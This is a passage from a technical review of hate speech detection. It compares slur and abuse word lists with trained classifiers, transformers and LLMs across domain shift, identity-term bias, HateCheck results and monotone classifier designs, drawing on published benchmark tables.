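| OLID | FRENK | 69.4 | 69.7 | 16.8% | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| FRENK | OLID | 72.4 | 73.6 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 18.3% |

The gains in F1 were significant except when both the training and test data came from OLID, whose test set had only 860 messages. Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Of the 1,351 harmless FRENK test comments, BERT alone flagged about 210 and the vote flagged about 180.

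Markov and Daelemans attribute the improvement to the support vector machine making different mistakes from the transformers, since its predictions correlated only weakly with theirs. Using another neural network as the third voter usually helped less. They never tested the support vector machine without its word list, so it is unknown how much the list contributed. The list probably isn't why there were fewer false alarms, because about 79% of the messages that the support vector machine wrongly flagged contained an offensive word in a harmless context, compared with about 69% for BERT and 70% for RoBERTa.

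## Do word lists hold up better than trained models on text from a new source?

A carefully made word list beat the trained classifiers of 2018 on text from a new source, mainly because it caught explicit abuse. Large language models that work from instructions have since made domain shift, the mismatch between the messages a model learned from and those it has to classify, much less of a problem, but recent tests of these models did not include a word list.

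### What a model learns from one source

A classifier also learns accidental clues from its training data, such as the link between sport and sexist abuse in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Wiegand and colleagues found that "football" occurs 90 times in this dataset and predicts abuse with 95% precision. About 35% of all the tweets are abusive, so the odds of abuse are about 0.55 to 1 overall and 19 to 1 for tweets with "football". A classifier that treats each word as independent evidence would multiply the odds of abuse by about 35 for any tweet containing the word.

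Giving weight to the word "football" helps a trained model as long as the test tweets come from the same dataset. In one of them, the writer says he would rather brush his teeth with sandpaper than watch football with a girl. The tweet contains no abusive word, so "football" is one of the best clues to its label. On text from other sources, the same weight mainly causes false alarms.

The style of individual writers can mislead a model in the same way. According to Yin and Zubiaga, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in the Waseem data, and their tweets are in both the training and the test set. A model can therefore score well partly by recognising how those two users write.

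A word list made from other sources avoids both problems, since "football" isn't on it and it contains nothing about those two users. But it doesn't help when the definition of abuse changes between datasets. Yin and Zubiaga report that models transfer better when the labels are broad, such as "toxic" or "offensive", than when they mark specific kinds of hate speech.

### How far scores fall

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt published detectors and tested them on four datasets. The labels mark personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, hate speech in the Davidson tweets, racism and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and hatred of refugees and Muslims in a set of 2,435 tweets. The table shows macro-F1, with scores on the detector's own dataset in bold.

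| Detector and training data | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem and Hovy | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Simple neural network on characters, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network, Davidson | 0.11 | **0.70** | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network, Waseem and Hovy | 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.83** | 0.44 |
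| Convolutional-recurrent network, refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.81** |
| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy | 0.23 | 0.33 | **0.78** | 0.47 |

Scores fell from between 0.70 and 0.86 on text from the source used for training to between 0.11 and 0.51 on text from other sources. Based on the class sizes, a program that labels everything harmless would do at least as well in 12 of the 18 tests on unfamiliar data. The score of 0.11 is about what a program would get by labeling every Wikipedia comment an attack.

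The choice of algorithm mattered little. When the team retrained four of the detectors on every dataset, their scores on any one dataset differed by at most 0.07. Better algorithms alone were therefore unlikely to solve the problem, at least with the methods of the time.

Some of the loss comes from confusing offensive language with hate speech. Four of the five detectors not trained on the Davidson data each labelled 60% to 77% of its offensive tweets as hateful. The fifth labelled 89% of them as not hateful, but only because over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary and it had learned to treat unknown words as harmless. Gröndahl and colleagues recommend trying methods that ignore single curse words. A list of group slurs fits that advice, but a list full of general swearing would also mislabel offensive tweets as hateful.

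### Training on one source and testing on another

Wiegand and colleagues tested their long list of 2,989 words on four datasets: 1,525 Usenet messages from Razavi and colleagues, 3,438 web posts from Warner and Hirschberg, the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and 115,643 Wikipedia comments from Wulczyn and colleagues. They trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on each of the other three.

The team ranked the words on its list by how confident its word classifier had been that each was abusive, and used the ranks as features for a support vector machine rather than simply looking up words. The support vector machine still needed labelled posts from some source, but it could only learn about words on the list. It was compared with three models that used the whole text: FastText, which averages word vectors; a recurrent network; and a support vector machine with the features of Nobata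 and colleagues.

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 100. "Home" means training and testing on the same dataset, and "away" is the average over the three other training sets. Each column of trained models shows the best score of the three.

| Test data | Trained models, home | Long list, home | Trained models, away | Long list, away | Hatebase, away | Calling everything harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
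| Usenet | 83.4 | 75.7 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| Web posts | 78.2 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 46.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | 84.1 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| Wikipedia | 90.0 | 78.4 | 59.3 | 72.1 | 45.8 | 46.9 |

When the test text came from the same source as the training text, the word list scored below the best trained model on every dataset, by 20 points on the tweets. On text from a new source, the list scored higher on all four datasets. The best trained scores fell by 19 to 31 points, while the list's fell by at most about six.

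The list also scored higher than the best trained model in 10 of the 12 pairings. In one of the other two, the list scored 74.8 on Usenet, while the classifier with Nobata and colleagues' features scored 75.1 after training on the Wikipedia comments. That training set has over 100,000 comments, which may include enough abusive words to make up for the classifier also learning the wrong topics. But it helped less on the web posts and the tweets, where the list stayed ahead by three points and seven points respectively.

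The quality of the list also mattered. The team made a second list of 2,989 words using only embeddings. It scored slightly higher than their main list on the web posts (65.2 against 64.3) but five to nine points lower on the other three datasets.

Hatebase's small size and ambiguous entries may not fully explain its poor result. Its classifier used only the frequency of listed words, and in 9 of the 12 pairings it scored exactly the same as calling everything harmless. The team's own short list of 551 judged words had the same problem whenever the training data were the Wikipedia comments, few of which are abusive. The support vector machine probably learned to flag nothing because that produced the fewest errors. When the training data were the Waseem and Hovy tweets, Hatebase scored 63.5 on the web posts, only about one point less than the long list. The long list's richer features may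 therefore explain part of its lead over the shorter lists.

### The advantage is in explicit abuse

The long list did worst on the web posts and on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, where much of the abuse is implicit. To check whether implicit abuse was the reason, Wiegand and colleagues asked raters to mark abusive words in the abusive posts, without showing them any list. They then repeated the evaluation, leaving out abusive posts with no marked word.

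| Test data | Abusive posts included | Nobata and colleagues' features, away | Long list, away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web posts | All | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| Web posts | Explicit only | 64.6 | 80.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | All | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | Explicit only | 64.2 | 73.1 |

When the test kept only posts that a list of abusive words has a chance of catching, the list's lead over the trained classifier more than doubled on the web posts and almost doubled on the tweets. The increase is partly a result of selecting posts this way, but it also shows that the list's advantage comes from these posts. The trained classifier did much worse than the list on them, even though they are easier.

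Newer models also struggle to detect implicit abuse. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes earlier research in which transformers separated explicit hate well from other text but grouped implicit hate with harmless messages. A developer can't expect a word list to solve this. On a platform where most of the abuse is implicit, a list's stable performance across sources only means that it misses implicit abuse in all of them.

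### Marking toxic words with BERT

The 2018 comparison predates BERT, which performs better on text from new sources than earlier networks do. Yin and Zubiaga cite a study in which BERT's macro-F1 still fell by 2 to 30 points when it was trained on one of four datasets and tested on another.

Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, compared how well BERT and word lists mark the toxic words in a message, rather than classify the whole message. They used news comments from the SemEval-2021 competition and posts from HateXplain, in which people had highlighted the toxic parts. The table shows F1 for the characters marked in messages already known to be toxic.

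| Method | HateXplain, home | HateXplain, away | News comments, home | News comments, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| List made from the training messages | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Wiegand and colleagues' 551 words | 47.4 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Wiegand and colleagues' long list | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

The ready-made lists learn nothing from either dataset, so their scores don't depend on which one was used for training. Both lists beat BERT when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, in both directions. They also did so when a separate classifier first had to decide whether each message was toxic.

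The list made from the training messages did worst on new text. It contained the words that people had most often highlighted in one dataset, so its performance fell even more than BERT's when the vocabulary changed. A word list therefore protects against domain shift only if its words don't depend on the training source.

Schouten and colleagues also examined samples of the errors. On the news comments, 1.7% of the long list's errors involved missing explicitly toxic words, compared with 32.3% of BERT's. BERT sometimes marked the target of an insult, such as "republican", as part of the insult. For the lists, the program also matched words inside other words, finding "ho" in "somehow" and "lame" in "blame". Matching only whole words would fix this, but then "stupid" would no longer match "stupidity".

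Lists have an advantage on this task because people mostly highlight single words. The team notes that language models generalised better in earlier tests on whole messages. Many labels were questionable, including those for 41% of the sampled errors on HateXplain.

### Lists of words to distrust

Another approach trains a model to rely less on the words in a list. The list usually contains names of groups, such as "women" or "Jews", rather than slurs. Hate speech mentions these groups often, so a model may learn to treat their names as signs of hate.

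Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, argue that fixed lists miss many misleading words and go out of date. One of their examples is a classifier that flagged "Genocide is never ok". Their method finds such words while BERT is training. After each pass through the training data, it does the following:

1. It ranks the words that most influence the model's decisions on the source data.
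2. It looks at the model's errors on a small labelled sample from the new source and picks out the words that caused them, leaving out words that also led to correct answers.
3. It keeps the words that appear in both places and penalises the model for relying on them in the next pass.

The training objective is

L = L′ + λ Σ φ(t)²,

where L′ is the ordinary classification loss, φ(t) is the influence of suspect word t on the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

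The team trained models on each of three datasets (HatEval, Dynamic, and Waseem and Hovy) and tested them on the other two. Plain BERT averaged a macro-F1 of 57.3. Penalising a fixed list of group names gave 57.6 to 58.8, depending on how the team measured a word's influence. Penalising the words its method found gave 58.4 to 58.9, and combining both gave 58.8 to 59.0.

These gains of one or two points are small, and scores for the same pairing often varied by that much between runs. The method was somewhat more reliable than the fixed list, as it significantly outperformed plain BERT in three or four of the six pairings, while the fixed list did so in none to three. Letting BERT read unlabelled text from the new source before training raised the average to only 58.1 by itself, but to between 59.6 and 60.8 when combined with the penalty.

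The method also needs about 1,000 labelled messages from the new source to find the errors, and a developer who has those could train a model on them instead.

### Tests from 2026

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on one of three datasets (Davidson, HatEval or HateXplain), tested it on another, and then gave it labelled messages from the new dataset. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random hateful message higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. BERT averaged 0.672 without new labels and reached 0.765 with 200, 0.852 with 1,000 and 0.891 with 2,000.

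Llama-3-8B, a small LLM, reached 0.874 without any labels from the new source. It received only instructions and two example posts from elsewhere.

| Test data | BERT trained on another dataset (two versions) | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 0.655, 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Davidson | 0.612, 0.703 | 0.945 |
| HateXplain | 0.669, 0.690 | 0.877 |

The model never sees the training set, so it can't learn a false clue like "football" from that data. This is also the main advantage of a word list. Unlike a list, the model can take the rest of the message into account.

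The Davidson score is inflated because the team left out most of the tweets that were offensive but not hateful and counted the rest as hate speech. Llama's training data may also have included some of the test posts, since all three datasets are older than the model. To check, Shubeli and colleagues tested OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, on another dataset after removing every text that matched those data. It still reached 0.870, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result. Model size or quality does matter, though, since the much smaller OLMo-1B averaged 0.654 on the original datasets, slightly worse than BERT.

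A model with a good AUC can still misclassify many posts if its threshold is in the wrong place. On HateXplain, Llama disagreed with the human label for 35% of the posts it was most confident about, and 99% of these errors were false alarms. A platform would therefore need some labelled messages of its own to choose a threshold.

Fine-tuning an LLM on many datasets also improves its scores on new ones. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 36 datasets, then trained further versions, leaving out one test dataset each time. Over 17 tasks, the average score was 70.3 with the test dataset included in training, 56.4 with it left out, and 50.4 without fine-tuning.

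Much of that gap comes from tasks with unusual categories, which a model can hardly guess without seeing examples. On the five tasks that only ask whether a text is, for example, sexist or offensive, the averages were 78.2, 73.2 and 67.4, so leaving out the dataset lowered the average by only five points. Leaving out one dataset is an easier test than a truly new source, though, because many of the remaining datasets also consist of tweets. On HatEval, where Perelló and colleagues' n-gram classifier had also failed on the English test tweets, fine-tuning didn't help. The model scored 56.8 with the HatEval training data and 58.1 without any fine-tuning.

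Smaller transformers still perform much worse on text from a new source, and *xList-Hate* (2026) describes the same weakness in models fine-tuned on a single dataset. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on English tweets and tested it on another dataset in English, French and Arabic. Changing the dataset hurt performance more than changing the language did. Some of that drop must come from the labels, because the team counted every post in the new dataset that wasn't "normal" as offensive. That made 88% of the English test posts offensive, compared with about a third of the training tweets.

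## When does it help to ignore the other words in a message?

A classifier that weighs every word can let friendly words cancel out a slur. Matching against a hate-word list avoids this by ignoring every word not on the list. This helps when the other words have nothing to do with the attack, but is a drawback when they change the message's meaning, as in a quotation or a denial.

### Harmless words don't undo an attack

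Gröndahl and colleagues argued in 2018 that adding hateful material to an ordinary message makes it hateful, but adding ordinary material to a hateful message need not make it harmless. Someone who follows a racist insult with three remarks about the weather has still posted a racist insult. Standard classifiers treat the two classes symmetrically, choosing the one that the whole text resembles more. Their decision therefore depends on how much of the text is hateful, when it should depend on whether any of it is.

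The team found that adding unrelated harmless words to hateful messages lowered classifiers' scores on them. They recommend methods that respond only to signs of hate and ignore everything else, and they suggest a return to keyword methods as one possibility. However, they never tested a word list, and they acknowledge that lists used alone do poorly compared with n-grams. They also kept the classifiers and trained them on hateful messages with harmless text mixed in, which restored much of the lost performance for six of their seven models.

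The first half of the argument is true of hateful material in general but not of every word that looks hateful. When the team added a common swear word to "You are great", the toxicity score from Google's Perspective rose from 0.03 to 0.82. With "I love you", it rose from 0.02 to 0.77. Neither sentence became an attack on anyone, but a keyword method with that swear word on its list would flag both, so the argument depends on which words are on the list.

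### The arithmetic

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, adds the weights of a message's words to a constant b and converts the sum z into a probability p that the message is hate speech. Suppose b = −2 and a slur has a weight of +5. A message whose only weighted word is the slur gets z = 3 and p = 0.95. If the message also contains five friendly words with weights of −0.8 each, then z = −2 + 5 − 4 = −1 and p = 0.27. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the first message but not the second, although both contain the slur.

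Lookup calculates something simpler. Let x_j be 1 if listed term j is in the message and 0 if it isn't. The verdict is

f(x) = max x_j over all listed terms,

which is 1 as soon as one listed term is present. Adding a word can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, so the maximum can't fall. Mathematicians call a function with this property monotone.

A weighted list is monotone too if it adds up its weights and none is negative. A trained lexicon may not be, because it can learn negative weights. The one near the start of the report had a weight of −0.3 for "bird", so adding "bird" to the example message with a severe slur would lower the probability from 0.82 to 0.77.

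A program that measures the share of listed words in a message also isn't monotone. One slur among four words is 25%, but one among twenty is 5%. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) makes the same point about malware detectors, where features that record proportions usually aren't monotone because adding material changes the proportion.

### Classifiers that share the property

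Malware researchers have worked on this problem for years, since a harmful program stays harmful however much innocent code surrounds it. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) uses monotonicity as one of its formal requirements, meaning that increasing one feature while the others stay the same must not lower the score. Adding content therefore can't lower a detector's score if additions can only increase its features and the classifier is monotone in all of them.

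The simplest way to get a monotone classifier is to forbid negative weights. The friendly words in the example above would then have weights of at least zero, so they could not lower the probability below 0.95. A monotone neural network needs non-negative weights in every layer and activation functions that never decrease. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains that such a model can recognise only features of the class it is looking for, so nothing in the input can count as evidence against that class.

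According to *More Is Never Less* (2026), non-negative weights eliminated evasion for linear malware detectors and nearly eliminated it for a neural network, but they also reduced accuracy. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) started with strict constraints, then loosened them to recover some accuracy. Transformers are harder to constrain. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) builds the constraint into one part of each layer and reports that the models became more robust, but it doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole model.

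*More Is Never Less* instead scores each text string in a program separately and takes the highest score, so adding a string can't lower the result. The same method could score a social media post sentence by sentence. If the slur from the example is in one sentence and the five friendly words are in the next, the sentences score 0.95 and 0.002, and the post gets 0.95. Friendly words in the same sentence as the slur could still lower the score.

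That weakness is partly useful for hate speech. A classifier that processes one sentence at a time can still detect that a slur is quoted, but it would miss a clue in the next sentence, such as "A man shouted that at me yesterday".

The malware studies don't show how much these constraints would worsen hate speech detection. The loss is probably larger than in malware detection, because the words around an insult sometimes make it harmless, whereas innocent code doesn't make the malicious part of a program harmless.

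### Identity words

A second advantage of a slur list over a learned model is that it can leave out the names of groups. Learned models often treat these names, called identity terms, as signs of hate. According to *SS-BERT* (2021), BERT gives too much weight to them and too little to their context.

Suppose the linear model has learned a weight of +3 for "gay". "My brother is gay" then gets z = 1 and p = 0.73. "I love my gay brother" gets z = 0.2 and p = 0.55 if "love" has a weight of −0.8. Forbidding negative weights makes this worse, since "love" can no longer offset "gay" and the second sentence also rises to 0.73. A monotone classifier is safe only if its positive weights are on the right words. A precise slur list meets that condition because people chose the words.

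Perspective's developers knew about the problem early. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares the first version of its toxicity model with the sixth, which used techniques for reducing the bias. The first version scored harmless comments too high when they contained "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". The sixth did this less, but was still biased. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) still found "gay" in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 0.7% of all the texts. One of the researchers read 50 of the toxic-scored texts containing "gay" and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

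*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested Perspective and commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI by replacing the name of a minority in a sentence with that of the corresponding majority. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences scored on average 0.24 higher with "gay" than with its majority counterpart, but only 0.05 higher with "LGBTQ+", so the scores depended more on the particular word than on the group. Google's service did worst on one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, flagging 385 of them although half were harmless.

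The team also read samples of each service's errors to find their causes. Neutral statements that contained an identity word made up from 6% of false alarms for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9%.

In their sample of missed hate speech, where nobody was trying to fool the system, positive words such as "lucky" or "health" accounted for only 4% to 9% of the misses, while implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28%. Many of the texts came from ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of hate without slurs, so a slur list wouldn't have caught most of the messages with positive words either.

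More recent models still rely on identity words. In the 2026 study *Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, Keehnen, Kumova Metin and colleagues used 36 datasets to train HateBERT, a version of BERT that had already been trained on a large amount of abusive text. Words for religions, ethnic groups, genders and migrants were among the words that most strongly pushed it towards classifying a message as hate. One correction is the penalty on group names that Bose and colleagues tested, described in the previous section. Another is to add harmless messages containing those names to the training data.

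Some slur lists still flag harmless messages. "Queer" is an insult in some messages and an ordinary identity word in others, so a list that includes it flags many people for describing themselves.

### HateCheck

Ignoring the other words works badly when they deny, quote or condemn something hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short sentences for *HateCheck* to test how detectors handle such cases, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The sentences form 29 tests, 18 of hateful content and 11 of harmless content that resembles it. Most come from templates in which the team filled a gap with the name of each of seven groups in turn. Five people checked every sentence and agreed almost perfectly on the labels.

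The team ran the tests on two versions of BERT, one trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on about 100,000 tweets collected by Founta and colleagues, and on two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of sentences each detector classified correctly in some of the tests, where guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Right answer | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
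|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Attack with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slur in another, harmless meaning | Harmless | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Swearing at nobody | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
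| Neutral statement naming a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statement naming a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Condemning hate without a full quotation | Harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| All hateful sentences | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

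The learned models took every word as input, but the words that mattered had little effect on their output. Perspective flagged 96% of the negated sentences, so "No" at the beginning hardly changed the result. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged about four in five of the neutral or kind sentences about a group, another example of the identity-word problem.

SiftNinja's results look like those of a short slur list. It caught half of the attacks with slurs and almost nothing else, and it got most of the harmless sentences right unless they contained a slur. It was therefore the best of the four on negation and counter-speech, but it missed too much hate speech to work as a general detector.

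The results for attacks with slurs favour lists. A list of the slurs in those 144 sentences would find all of them, while even Perspective missed a third. But these attacks make up only about 6% of the hateful sentences, and the same list would fail every test of reclaimed slurs and of slurs used with a harmless meaning.

### Why the property itself causes errors

HateCheck also shows a limit that no improvement of the list can remove. The harmless "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful" contains every word of the hateful "Muslims are scum". If adding words to a message can never lower its score, as with a list of non-negative weights, a detector that flags the hateful sentence must also flag the harmless one. The same is true of "I hate trans people" and "I don't hate trans people".

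A slur list flags neither sentence, because "scum" and "hate" aren't slurs, so it correctly ignores the harmless sentence but misses the hateful one. If a slur replaced "scum", the list would flag both.

The asymmetry argument therefore holds when the added words are unrelated to the insult, such as remarks about the weather. But a remark about the insult itself can turn the message into a report or a criticism. A detector that has to distinguish these from insults must be able to lower its score when words are added.

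### Recent models on the same tests

Large language models now classify most HateCheck sentences correctly. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash with instructions only. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy calculated from Röttger and colleagues' figures is 0.56 and 0.57 for the two BERT models, 0.69 for Perspective and 0.48 for SiftNinja. Keehnen and colleagues' smaller HateBERT classified 88% of the sentences correctly, compared with 63% and 60% for the older BERTs, but negation remained one of its weak points.

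MiniMax still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Its explanations identified the quotation but cited the derogatory phrase as a problem anyway. MiniMax classified 84% of these sentences correctly, compared with 16% for Perspective.

Other errors come from differing definitions of hate speech. All four models in Wang and Song's test misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse that attacks no protected group, such as "You are human garbage". The models labelled this abuse as hate speech, but HateCheck doesn't.

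Identity words cause far fewer false alarms than they used to. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the name of the group, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and most other gaps disappeared.

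Hy4 still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A slur list can't close this gap because the sentences contain no slurs.

These scores probably overstate how well the models detect hate speech in real posts. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the models' training data may include it, and its sentences average nine words and are clearer than most posts. Keehnen and colleagues also ran their model, which had done very well on HateCheck, on Bluesky posts about the 2024 European football championship. It caught two of the five hateful posts they had found there and raised 131 false alarms.

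HateCheck also doesn't test the asymmetry argument directly, because none of its 29 tests adds unrelated text to a hateful message. A model could classify every test sentence correctly and still miss one slur in a long, friendly post.

Reclaimed slurs in real posts remain much harder to classify than those in HateCheck. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems based on language models, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the targeted community judged each post, and about 59% of the uses were reclaimed. The systems' agreement with these judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was between −0.10 and 0.30.

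Lookup would flag all 300 posts and be right on about 41% of them. Calling every post reclaimed would be right on about 59%. Only two of the eight systems beat that, both after the researchers had added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems' instructions. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, as lookup would. The community members also assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which posts often don't reveal. When a post doesn't reveal this, neither lookup nor reading the other words can show whether the use is reclaimed.

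### Terms and purposes

Whether to ignore the context of a term depends on how people use it and on what a mistake costs. Let p be the share of messages with the term that are hateful, m the cost of missing a hateful message, and c the cost of a false alarm. Flagging every message with the term is better than flagging none of them if p m > (1 − p) c, or

m/c > (1 − p)/p.

In the Reddit comments that Kurrek and colleagues collected, 38% of the uses of the slur for Black people were derogatory. If those uses count as hateful, flagging every comment with the slur is better than flagging none only when a miss is at least 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For the slurs for gay and transgender people, about 59% of uses were derogatory, so a miss needs to be only 0.7 times as bad. For a word like "yellow", with 20 hateful messages in 2,000, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad.

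If a flag only sends the message to a moderator, a false alarm takes a few seconds to read, and ignoring the other words makes sense for most severe slurs. If the program deletes the message, a false alarm can silence someone who was describing abuse or talking to friends. Ignoring the other words then makes sense only for slurs that people in that community rarely quote, discuss or reclaim. It also makes sense where the rule forbids the word itself, as in a children's chat that bans slurs regardless of who uses them or why, because the other words can't change whether the message breaks the rule.

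Swear words, identity words and insults with an everyday meaning fail the test for almost any purpose, because people mostly use them without attacking a group. If a platform already has a good classifier, the relevant p is the share of messages that are hateful among those that contain the term and that the classifier judged harmless. The better the classifier handles context, the smaller that share is, and the less the platform gains by overruling the classifier.

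## Do transformers and large language models still need word lists?

Transformers and LLMs detect hate speech better than n-gram classifiers, though often by only a few points of F1 when both are trained on the same data. A word list can still help them find slurs they would otherwise miss. In the most direct recent test, adding a word list raised the F1 of LLM-based detectors by a median of three points.

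### Transformers and n-grams on the same data

In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025) compared 38 model configurations, from decision trees to transformers. Their main dataset combined 48,049 posts from the Davidson tweets, the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and a set of comments labelled as insulting or not. They counted offensive tweets and insults as hateful, so 58% of the posts were labelled hateful. The older classifiers used words weighted by TF-IDF.

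| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| CatBoost (many small decision trees) | 94.9 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| Support vector machine | 94.3 | 85.2 | 89.5 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Best neural network older than transformers | 90.9 | 86.6 | 88.6 |

RoBERTa did best by a very small margin. The transformers' advantage is in recall. For every 1,000 hateful posts, CatBoost missed about 152 and wrongly flagged 46 harmless posts, while BERT missed 76 and wrongly flagged 73.

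The team also repeated the test after removing common words and special characters from the text. BERT's F1 fell to 90.9, while the support vector machine's barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.6. BERT's lead over the best older classifier shrank from 3.0 points to 1.3, so more than half of it seems to depend on what was removed, such as function words and punctuation.

This dataset favors methods that spot words. About three quarters of its hateful posts are Davidson tweets, all of which contain a Hatebase term. It also merges offensive language with hate speech, which removes the distinction that n-gram methods are worst at making.

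Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, used a much larger collection, MetaHate, with 1.2 million comments from 36 older datasets. About a fifth of the comments are hateful. The best model was ELECTRA, a transformer trained to detect which words in a text another model has replaced. It reached an F1 of 0.898, compared with 0.838 for a support vector machine with TF-IDF features, and made just under a third fewer errors.

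The 0.898 score matches an average weighted by class size, which overstates how well ELECTRA detects hate speech. ELECTRA found 19,882 hateful comments, missed 3,393 and wrongly flagged 8,215, giving a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.77 for hate speech. Labelling every comment harmless would give a weighted F1 of 0.70, which is higher than the 0.65 that GPT-2, an early language model, got in the same comparison.

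In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), Nge, Su and colleagues included two newer LLMs, Google's Gemma-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and trained all the models on the same data. Their n-gram-style classifier used a variant of TF-IDF that favours words typical of one class. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

| Data | TF-IDF | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Gemma-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
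|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from Gab and Reddit | 0.874 | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| Sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront | 0.558 | 0.772 | 0.811 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Tweets by extremist groups, much of the hate implicit | 0.412 | 0.444 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.483 |
| All merged | 0.777 | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

On Gab and Reddit, TF-IDF came within four points of the best model and beat Gemma-7B. On Stormfront, where only 11% of the sentences are hateful, it did little better than the 0.47 a classifier would score by labeling everything harmless. No model did well on the extremist groups' tweets, but something may be wrong with that test, since the TF-IDF classifier's AUC was 0.312, worse than guessing.

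TF-IDF seemed to catch up when the team enlarged the training data with copies of hateful posts altered with synonyms, typos and paraphrasing. Its accuracy on Stormfront rose from 89.7% to 98.2%, higher than that of any model trained on the original data. The new figure is suspiciously high. The team trained this classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data for testing. If the 98.2% comes from those tests, altered copies of a test sentence may have been among the training examples, which would inflate the accuracy.

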